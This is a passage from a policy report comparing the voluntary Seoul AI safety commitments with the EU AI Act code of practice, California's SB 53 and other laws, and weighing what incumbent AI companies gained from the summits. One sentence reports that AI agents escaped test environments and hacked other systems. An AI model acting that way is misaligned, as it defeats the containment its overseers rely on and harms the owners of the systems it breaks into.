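Ritchie and colleagues nevertheless propose a law that would build on the Seoul commitments. It would require companies to avoid imposing intolerable risks on society, protect their models from theft and give information to a regulator with enforcement powers. They argue that Britain could set a high standard without driving companies away, because many already do much of this. That is a practical way to get a law passed, but a government afraid of losing companies may hesitate to require anything they do not already do.

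### How the EU turned practices into duties

The EU had decided to regulate general-purpose AI models before the Seoul summit. The European Parliament added them to its version of the AI Act in June 2023, and legislators passed the Act in March 2024, two months before companies signed the Seoul commitments. Article 55 requires providers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and secure the models and the computers they run on against attack.

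The Seoul commitments therefore cannot be the reason the EU has these duties, but they may have shaped the details. The Act left those details to a code of practice, which independent experts wrote between October 2024 and July 2025. Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but those that don't must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

The safety chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) cites the Act as the legal basis for each of its ten commitments, which name neither the Seoul text nor any company's framework. But the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the drafters' influences in general terms, including "industry best practice", the experience of AI providers, academic research and international approaches. The drafters held separate workshops for providers,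 but also received hundreds of written submissions from industry, universities and civil society.

In their memo, Velasco and colleagues claim more directly that the code built on the summit commitments. Two of them were in a good position to know, since Yoshua Bengio chaired one of the code's working groups and Markus Anderljung was vice-chair of another. Both also had an interest in showing that the summits had achieved something.

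The drafts support their claim. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) required companies to identify a level at which risk would be "considered intolerable absent appropriate safeguards", which is very close to the definition of a threshold in the Seoul commitments. It also suggested gathering evidence of risk at every fourfold increase in effective compute, the interval that Anthropic had chosen for its tests in 2023. The final chapter replaced "intolerable" with "not acceptable" and let companies choose when to run the lighter tests, so the influence of the voluntary texts is easier to see in the first draft.

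*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the safety measures in the code's third draft with companies' own documents. For most of the measures, documents from at least five companies contained relevant passages. This is good evidence that the code followed existing practice, though a relevant passage may promise less than the code requires.

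Some of the resemblance may come from an older source, the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct. According to CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, the AI Act itself drew on that code, which also influenced the Seoul text. The EU could therefore have adopted similar provisions without taking them from the Seoul text.

### How California and New York used company frameworks

California's legislature was more open about its use of industry practice. Its law SB 53, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), includes a finding that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice. The legislature added that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient", and concluded that reporting had to be mandatory. This is the most direct evidence for the adoption hypothesis, because legislators named the voluntary practice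 and gave its shortcomings as a reason for the law. However, they referred to what companies had done and did not mention the Seoul summit.

California's legislature passed SB 1047, a stricter bill than SB 53, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of experts to propose a different approach. He signed SB 53, which follows the experts' recommendations, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

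Legislators weakened SB 53 on its way through the legislature. The official analysis for the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the changes they made "to address opposition concerns":

- They dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030.
- They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.
- They took away the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers.
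- They let companies keep their assessments of models used internally out of public view, and gave a state agency confidential summaries instead.

The listed opponents were technology and business groups, including the Chamber of Progress and TechNet. Anthropic supported the bill, so its warning about legislating too early was not an objection to every law.

This record includes successive drafts, a list of objectors and an official explanation for the changes, all of which are missing for the Seoul commitments. It is better evidence of industry influence than anything in the summit texts. But it concerns ordinary lobbying over a state law, and the analysis does not mention anyone using the summit pledges to argue for a weaker bill. Some of the changes tidied up definitions, which is not necessarily against the public interest. Dropping the audits is harder to defend on those grounds, and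 it brought the law closer to the Seoul commitments, which make outside assessment optional.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also applies only to large frontier developers. Since a 2026 amendment, it has closely followed California's approach of requiring companies to publish a framework and follow it. It gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually gives them 15 days. Newsom had presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

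### The Seoul promises, clause by clause

The table compares the main promises made in Seoul with the EU code and California's law. The EU column describes what companies that sign the code agree to do to comply with the Act.

| Seoul promise | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Assess risks before release, and at other times "as appropriate" | Full assessment before release, with lighter tests throughout the model's life | Publish a summary of the risk assessments with each new model |
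| Set thresholds for intolerable risk | Define measurable risk tiers, justify them and add a safety margin | Describe the thresholds the company uses |
| Explain the safeguards | Use safeguards that withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them | Describe the safeguards |
| Stop if safeguards cannot keep risk below the threshold | Proceed only if the company finds the risks acceptable; otherwise restrict, withhold or recall the model | No separate duty to stop, but the company must follow its own framework |
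| Assign roles and resources | Give named parts of the management responsibility for risk, with enough staff, money and computing power | Describe internal governance |
| Publish the framework, with exceptions | Give regulators the full text; publish a summary only where needed to assess or reduce risk | Publish the framework, and explain any redactions |
| Explain what part outsiders play, "if at all" | Give independent evaluators free access, with an exception for models similar to ones already shown to be safe | Disclose how far outsiders took part |
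| Tell the public about changes, with reasons | Record how and why the framework changed, and send it to regulators within five working days | Publish important changes, with reasons, within 30 days |
| No promise to report incidents | Report within two to 15 days, depending on the harm | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |

The EU code goes furthest beyond Seoul in what it requires companies to show regulators. Before releasing a model, a company must send the EU's AI Office a report explaining why the risks are acceptable and when that conclusion would no longer hold. The report includes all relevant test results and at least five random examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test, so officials can look for mistakes instead of relying on a summary. Companies must also review their frameworks at least once a year and record any failure to follow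 them.

The code restores some of Britain's 2023 guidance that the Seoul text left out. Companies must report incidents, along with any patterns in near misses that may be connected to those incidents. They must give some outside evaluators the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, as the British government had also recommended. They may not normally delay publication of an evaluator's findings by more than 30 working days.

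The EU code, however, is weaker than the Seoul text on public disclosure. In Seoul, companies promised to publish their frameworks unless an exception applied, whereas under the code they publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary". California's law is closer to the Seoul promise.

Neither law sets a number or test result at which companies must stop. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. A framework must cover those risks, but the company decides how close to such an incident it will let a model come. According to the committee's analysis, the bill does not "prescribe any particular standards" for what companies disclose.

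In the example of Company A and Company B, the two companies set different thresholds for help with biological weapons. Company B would release a model that can guide an untrained person through making a known weapon, because its threshold is the ability to help an expert invent a new one. In California, the attorney general could act if Company B broke its own rule or lied about following it, but could not punish it simply for setting the threshold too high. In the EU, Company B could also propose its own threshold, but it would have to justify it to officials, who could reject its reasoning and find that it had not reduced the risks as the Act requires.

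California's approach also gives companies a reason to promise less, since a precise promise is easier to break than a vague one. A company could loosen its framework before releasing a model and take up to 30 days to publish the change. A month after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. The timing suggests the law may have contributed, but three other developers had already loosened their frameworks before it applied.

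Future industry practice will also affect what the laws require. California's law makes companies explain how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices". The EU code defines best practice as the practices that providers of the most advanced models accept as best. If those companies all became less careful, this benchmark would fall. The code reduces this risk by often requiring the state of the art, which a single careful company could advance.

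### Who can enforce the laws now

| Law | Enforced by | Maximum penalty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 for new models |
| California's SB 53 | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
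| New York's RAISE Act | State attorney general | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Ministry of Science and ICT | 30 million won, about $20,000 | In force since 22 January 2026, with at least a year's grace before fines |

The EU could fine a company with a turnover of €10 billion up to €300 million, while California could fine it at most $1 million per violation. A company that would lose more than the California fine by delaying a model might find it cheaper to break the state's law, if it were willing to accept the bad publicity.

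The EU's duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission could not demand information, gain access to models or order recalls until a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Providers of models released before the duties began have until 2027 to comply, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

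The first serious test may come soon. Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations into Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Both had disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think the Act's research exemption puts such testing beyond the Commission's reach. If they are right, the law is narrower in this respect than the Seoul commitments, which cover development as well as release.

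South Korea, which co-hosted the Seoul summit, passed its AI Basic Act seven months later, in December 2024. It requires developers of systems trained with very large amounts of computing power to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life and to set up a way to respond to accidents. The Act also covers labels for AI-generated material and the use of AI in sensitive areas such as health care and hiring. The safety duties resemble the first few Seoul promises, but the fines are small and would do little to deter a large developer.

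The United States still has no federal law on frontier AI. On 4 December 2026, the newsletter Transformer described three major proposals in Congress: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the draft SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require companies to get official approval before releasing an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies. These proposals depart from the central point of the Seoul model, which left each company the final say on whether its own model was safe enough.

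The Trump administration's position had already changed by then, for reasons that had little to do with the summits. In June 2025 the administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained of regulation "under the guise of national security". Less than a year later, it gave the center the job of reviewing AI models, as Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reported. The change came after a new model proved able to find serious weaknesses in widely used software.

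### Why the dates cannot settle the question

Comparing Britain and South Korea doesn't show whether the summits delayed binding law. Britain hosted a summit and passed no law, while South Korea co-hosted one and passed a law within the year. But the two countries differed in many other ways, including their governments, their industries and how far their bills had got before the summits.

Whether the pledges delayed British legislation depends on what Britain would have done without them. A researcher might normally estimate this by looking at similar countries that had no such pledges, but there are hardly any, because the companies that made the pledges sell their models around the world and most countries with a large AI industry took part in the summits. The host countries were not a random sample either. Sunak wanted Britain to lead on AI safety without new rules, so his preference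 for voluntary measures could explain both the summit and the absence of a law.

The prospect of binding law may also have shaped the pledges. The European Parliament voted for duties on general-purpose AI in June 2023, a month before the first companies made their pledges to the White House. Companies that expected regulation had good reason to develop practices they could later offer legislators as a model. If they did, a law that resembled the pledges would be evidence of the companies' good preparation as much as of the pledges' influence on the law.

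The voluntary texts and binding laws could also have had a common cause. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made politicians and the public more worried about AI, which increased demand for summits, pledges and laws at the same time. Political pressure later turned against regulation for reasons unrelated to the pledges. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* describes a "total reversal" in the US federal government's stance and a growing "regulatory chill" in the EU, and connects both with a campaign to portray regulation as bad for innovation.

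Records of particular decisions would be more useful than dates. Cabinet papers might show that British ministers shelved a bill because they thought the Seoul commitments were enough, or because an American company had threatened to cancel a data centre. Notes from the EU's workshops with providers might show which measures companies asked the drafters to remove. California has published enough to show what legislators removed from SB 53 to satisfy its opponents. Neither the British government nor the Commission has published a comparable account of its decisions.

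## Which advantages did established companies gain from the summits?

The leading AI companies gained private time with heads of government, public praise and influence over what counts as good safety practice. Whether the summits brought them investment or contracts is less clear, because companies can use a summit to announce deals they would have made anyway. There is no good evidence that the summits protected them from competitors, and some of their strongest new rivals never signed a summit pledge.

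### The Downing Street meeting

On 24 May 2023 Rishi Sunak and Chloe Smith, then the technology secretary, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they discussed dangers ranging from disinformation to "existential threats", voluntary measures the companies were considering, and possible international work on safety and regulation. The executives also agreed to work closely with the government's new AI taskforce, which had an initial £100 million of public money.

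The official account doesn't mention a summit, though Ritchie and colleagues report that the executives argued for one. Nineteen days later, in *PM London Tech Week speech*, Sunak (2023) announced that Britain would host one. He also said the three companies would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models for safety research.

The meeting let three companies discuss regulation with the prime minister before he had announced a summit. This was an advantage, but it did not come from the summit, which the meeting may have helped to bring about. The meeting also does not show that the companies wanted weak rules. Eight days earlier, Sam Altman of OpenAI had asked the US Senate for AI licensing rules.

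Other groups gave their views later and less directly. In September, two representatives of the prime minister, Matt Clifford and Jonathan Black, began talks with other countries and frontier AI companies, while Michelle Donelan hosted a roundtable for civil society groups, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction*. Officials counted 24 events before the summit, involving hundreds of people and organisations. In its summary of what it heard, the government recorded a warning that complex rules and compliance costs could favour "tech giants over startups and SMEs", and a suggestion that Britain might become a place of regulatory capture, to the benefit of large organisations based abroad.

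Critics seem to have had some effect on the agenda. According to PoliticsHome's *Key Players Remain Unconvinced About The Government’s AI Safety Summit*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said the government's first proposal was very much about existential risk and biosecurity. He said the government added subjects such as misinformation after feedback over the summer. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, who accused the industry of capturing the summit, also noticed the late change and welcomed it.

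### Who attended

Companies did not outnumber everyone else at Bletchley, but they had better access to the leaders' session on the second day.

| Meeting | Industry | Academia and civil society | Smaller companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, whole summit | 40 organisations | 46 organisations | 16 start-ups and scale-ups, not all of them AI developers |
| Bletchley, leaders' session | 10 listed | None listed, though Kak spoke | Inflection, Mistral and xAI |
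| Seoul, whole summit | 18 organisations | 9 organisations | A few, including Cohere and Mistral |
| New Delhi, public programme | Organised about 35% of 793 events | No separate figure | No separate figure |

The figure of 46 overstates civil society's presence, because the UK government counted universities, research funders and campaign groups together, along with Cohere's research lab and the Technology Innovation Institute, which develops its own models. Half of the 40 industry bodies had their headquarters in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023). UKTN classed 18 of the 34 technology companies as large and established, and found that the start-ups tended to be older and bigger ones.

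The official list of attendees included EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models, and Conjecture, Connor Leahy's company, although PoliticsHome had reported before the summit that only top technology firms would attend. Attending did not guarantee influence. Vidushi Marda, a delegate from the non-profit REAL ML, told Time that most of the important decisions were "pretty opaque" even to people attending the meetings.

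The second day was much more selective. Leaders of ten countries and the European Union met companies to discuss testing. The UK government listed ten industry participants, counting Google and Google DeepMind separately. The National's *Rishi Sunak to lead talks at first AI Safety Summit* (2023) reported that academics and civil society would also join this session. Kak spoke that day, but the published outcome presents the agreement as one between governments and companies.

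At Seoul, industry bodies outnumbered academic and civil society ones by two to one. Hugging Face, Stability AI and EleutherAI, all associated with open models, attended Bletchley but do not appear on the UK government's list for Seoul. The AI Now Institute is also missing from the list.

AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* argues that organisers have consistently reserved the second day of summits for closed talks between governments and industry, with very few civil society groups present. This description fits Bletchley but not Seoul, where selected companies joined the leaders on the first day, according to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*. The ministers' session on the second day also included academics and civil society.

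The New Delhi summit excluded civil society groups more explicitly. They could not attend on the day the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, spoke to heads of state and senior executives, according to Tech Policy Press' *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) also describes their exclusion from the main discussions when the chief executives were there. This was the first summit that people could attend without an invitation, but the public only got access to the exhibition halls, not to the leaders. The summit recorded 600,000 participants, although other counts are much lower.

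*India's 'AI Impact Summit' Promises Little More Than Spectacle* (Gupta, 2026), by the founder of the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, analysed the public programme. It found that government bodies helped organise about 40 per cent of the events, and multinational companies and industry associations another 35 per cent. These figures do not cover who spoke at the events or who changed a text. The summit also held a roundtable for chief executives but no equivalent for unions or human rights groups.

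OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic could probably have met most of these leaders without a summit, just as they had met Sunak. The leaders' session was more useful to younger companies such as Mistral and xAI. Uninvited developers lost a chance to influence the testing agreement, but it did not require anything of them.

### Influence over good practice

The British government described its 2023 guidance as a "point of reference" for companies writing safety policies, and the Seoul commitments then called for 16 companies to write such policies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had them, so they had less to change than the others, who could use the existing policies as models.

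METR compared the twelve published frameworks and found that all of them name who is accountable for following the policy and describe how the company will update it. Nine also specify how often the company will test its models. The other three are from Cohere, Nvidia and xAI, which all wrote their first frameworks after Seoul. Latecomers could therefore adopt the common outline but leave out the testing schedule, one of the parts that costs money to carry out.

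The White House commitments would have given the three leading companies much of this influence without the summits, but the Seoul deadline probably spread it faster. The burden on rivals was small, since writing a framework costs little compared with training a frontier model. The influence became more valuable once laws required the same practices.

### Public credit

The hosts gave companies favourable publicity for promises they had not yet carried out. The UK government announced the Seoul commitments as a historic first and named all 16 companies. At Bletchley, four developers had agreed to let the AI Safety Institute test their models before release. Less than a month before the Seoul announcement, Politico reported that three of them had not yet done so, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Eight of the eventual 20 Seoul signatories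 had received credit for signing but still had not published a full safety framework by December 2025.

Elon Musk got a different kind of publicity when Sunak interviewed him after the Bletchley summit on X, the social network Musk owns. In *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, written for the Institute for Government, a British think tank, Gill called the conversation "oddly deferential". Sunak sought Musk's approval for inviting China to the summit and did not challenge his prediction that work would become optional. But Musk's company xAI was months old, so the interview helped a challenger at least as much as it helped the established developers.

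In Paris, the companies used their time on stage to talk about innovation and show new products rather than explain how they had kept their Seoul promises. According to CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit*, many had complied, but none presented its framework there.

The publicity is well documented, but no sales figures or surveys show that customers or investors preferred a company because it had signed. The credit was also not limited to established companies, since others could sign later.

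### Investment and government deals

France announced €109 billion of investment at the Paris summit. The largest items in Business France's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* (2025) are a €50 billion data-centre campus that the United Arab Emirates will build and €20 billion from Brookfield, an asset manager. Together they make up nearly two-thirds of the total. The list also includes Fluidstack, a British computing company, the French telecoms group Iliad, and Mistral, one of the American developers' main European rivals, which planned its first computing cluster near Paris. Most of the named beneficiaries build or own data centres. The document does not mention OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

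The New Delhi pledges were larger, at $240 billion, according to Rediff's *AI Summit* (2026). Reliance promised $110 billion over seven years and Adani $100 billion by 2035. Spread evenly, these two pledges come to about $26 billion a year. That is about 4 per cent of what American technology giants were expected to spend in 2026, which NBC News' *India’s AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos* puts at more than $630 billion.

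The established developers gained more directly from partnerships. NBC News reported that OpenAI signed one with the Tata Group during the summit, while Anthropic announced one with Infosys and opened an office in Bangalore. These give both companies a route to Indian customers that a small developer would struggle to match. But a month before the summit, the AI Now Institute had already described a wave of such collaborations, including OpenAI's work in education and Anthropic's in agriculture. The summit gave the companies a good occasion to announce new deals and may have sped up some of them.

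At the Paris summit, a group of companies led by the investment firm General Catalyst announced plans to invest €150 billion in European AI over five years. The group also planned to work with the European Commission on a "drastically simplified AI regulatory framework", starting with a discussion among selected chief executives, according to Euronews' *Here's what has been announced at the AI Action Summit* (2025). This is better evidence of intent than an executive's pleased remark, because the companies announced an effort to change the rules and expected privileged access to the officials who write them. However, they wanted to change EU law, not a summit text. Simpler rules might also help start-ups, which find compliance harder than large companies do.

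Britain refused to sign the Paris statement, but two days after the summit it signed a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic on using AI in public services. The government later chose the company to help build an assistant for GOV.UK, its main website, and Anthropic says this work builds on the memorandum. The timing suggests a connection with the summit but doesn't prove one. OpenAI signed a similar memorandum in July 2025, when there was no summit.

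Deals of this kind can put rivals at a disadvantage. A government source told the Guardian that Britain did not invite competing bids for an agreement with Google Cloud because no money was changing hands, according to Tech Policy Press' *UK Deepens Dependence on US Tech With New OpenAI Partnership*. Officials who have built a service around one company's products may find it expensive to switch. But any such disadvantage comes from how the British government buys technology, and it would exist without the summits.

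### Did the summits protect incumbents from rivals?

Four companies joined the Seoul list in February 2025, taking it from 16 signatories to 20. None of them had been listed as a participant at the Seoul summit, so newcomers could join without having attended. Two of the four, MiniMax and 01.AI, were Chinese developers competing with the American ones.

Companies could also do well without taking part. DeepSeek and Moonshot, two Chinese developers, did not attend the Bletchley or Seoul summits or sign the Seoul commitments. Both have since become leading developers of open-weight models. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked first among open-weight models on an index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

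The best open-weight models are still some months behind the best closed ones. But DeepSeek and Moonshot, which developed their models outside the summit process, have released them and found users without falling further behind. This suggests that the summits did little to protect incumbents. They could still have had a small effect, since the gap might have been narrower without them. The two companies' success is also little evidence of how the summits affected European or American start-ups that never raised enough money to compete.

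The cost of entry explains the incumbents' lead much better than the summits do. Established companies spend far more on chips and data centres than most newcomers can afford. They can also pay scarce researchers more, and they learn from how millions of customers use their products. No summit text created these advantages, and the platform for public-interest AI proposed in Paris might even have reduced them slightly.

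The Seoul commitments may even have put incumbents at a small disadvantage. If a signatory and Moonshot, which has made no such commitments, had equally dangerous models, the signatory might have to withhold its own and give up the revenue. Anthropic gave a similar reason when it dropped its promise to pause even if its competitors did not.

### What the companies gave in return

Defenders of the summits can point out that companies made promises in return for these advantages, and that other people can now use those promises against them. When British parliamentarians criticised Google over Gemini 2.5 Pro, they had a specific text to quote. Researchers could score companies' frameworks because the companies had agreed to publish them, and California's legislators used the gaps in company reporting as a reason to make it compulsory. A court or consumer regulator might treat a broken promise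 as misleading, although none appears to have ruled on a summit promise yet.

The hosts of the Seoul summit also used their access to the companies to check on them. According to the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit day 1 and 2 programme*, the hosts planned to ask a limited number of participants how they were fulfilling the commitments made at Bletchley. Executives therefore had to explain their actions to heads of government, at least briefly.

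Governments gained expertise of their own. At Bletchley, Britain launched its AI Safety Institute, and governments planned to invest in testing, exchange staff and share results with countries where a model would be used. Gill thought this package would have looked like "the upper end of plausible outcomes" two weeks earlier. Deccan Herald's *Empty rhetoric of AI summits is failing the public* argues that Bletchley came closer than any later summit to "tangible requirements on tech companies". Even Leahy, who wanted AI development to stop, told Time that Britain had done "something really phenomenal", though he added that policy is not made at such meetings.

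Some of what governments gained was not new. In June, the three leading companies had already promised Britain access to their models, and Time pointed out that Sunak did not explain how the November agreement differed. That agreement did bring in more companies and other governments. The institute grew out of an existing taskforce, so Britain might have created it without a summit.

Not all the companies wanted the summits to demand less of them. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity", according to CSIS, and many civil society groups were equally disappointed that it had moved away from safety.

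This defence answers the claim that companies gave nothing in return for their advantages. It doesn't show that the exchange was fair, because companies can later weaken their promises, as four of them did, and still keep the contacts and publicity they gained.

### How strong is the evidence for each advantage?

In the table, "documented" means public records show that companies gained the advantage through a summit. "Plausible" means companies gained the advantage but might have done so without a summit. "Unsupported" means there is no good evidence for the advantage, or the evidence contradicts it.

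| Claimed advantage | Who received it | Would they have had it without the summits? | Burden on rivals | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to heads of government | Companies at the leaders' sessions | The three largest labs largely did already; younger companies probably not | Less chance to influence the texts | Documented |
| Influence over good practice | Mainly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | In part, through the White House commitments | The cost of writing a framework | Documented |
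| Public credit for signing | All Seoul signatories, including newcomers | Not in this form | None, as others could join | Documented |
| Extra sales or funding because of that credit | Nobody identified | Not applicable | None identified | Unsupported |
| Investment and commercial deals | Mostly data-centre companies; also Mistral, OpenAI and Anthropic | Probably, in many cases | Stronger competition for customers | Plausible |
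| Government partnerships | Anthropic, in February 2025 | Probably, since OpenAI signed a similar deal with no summit | Possible, if officials come to depend on one supplier | Plausible |
| Protection from competitors | Nobody identified | Not applicable | None identified; DeepSeek and Moonshot grew without signing | Unsupported |
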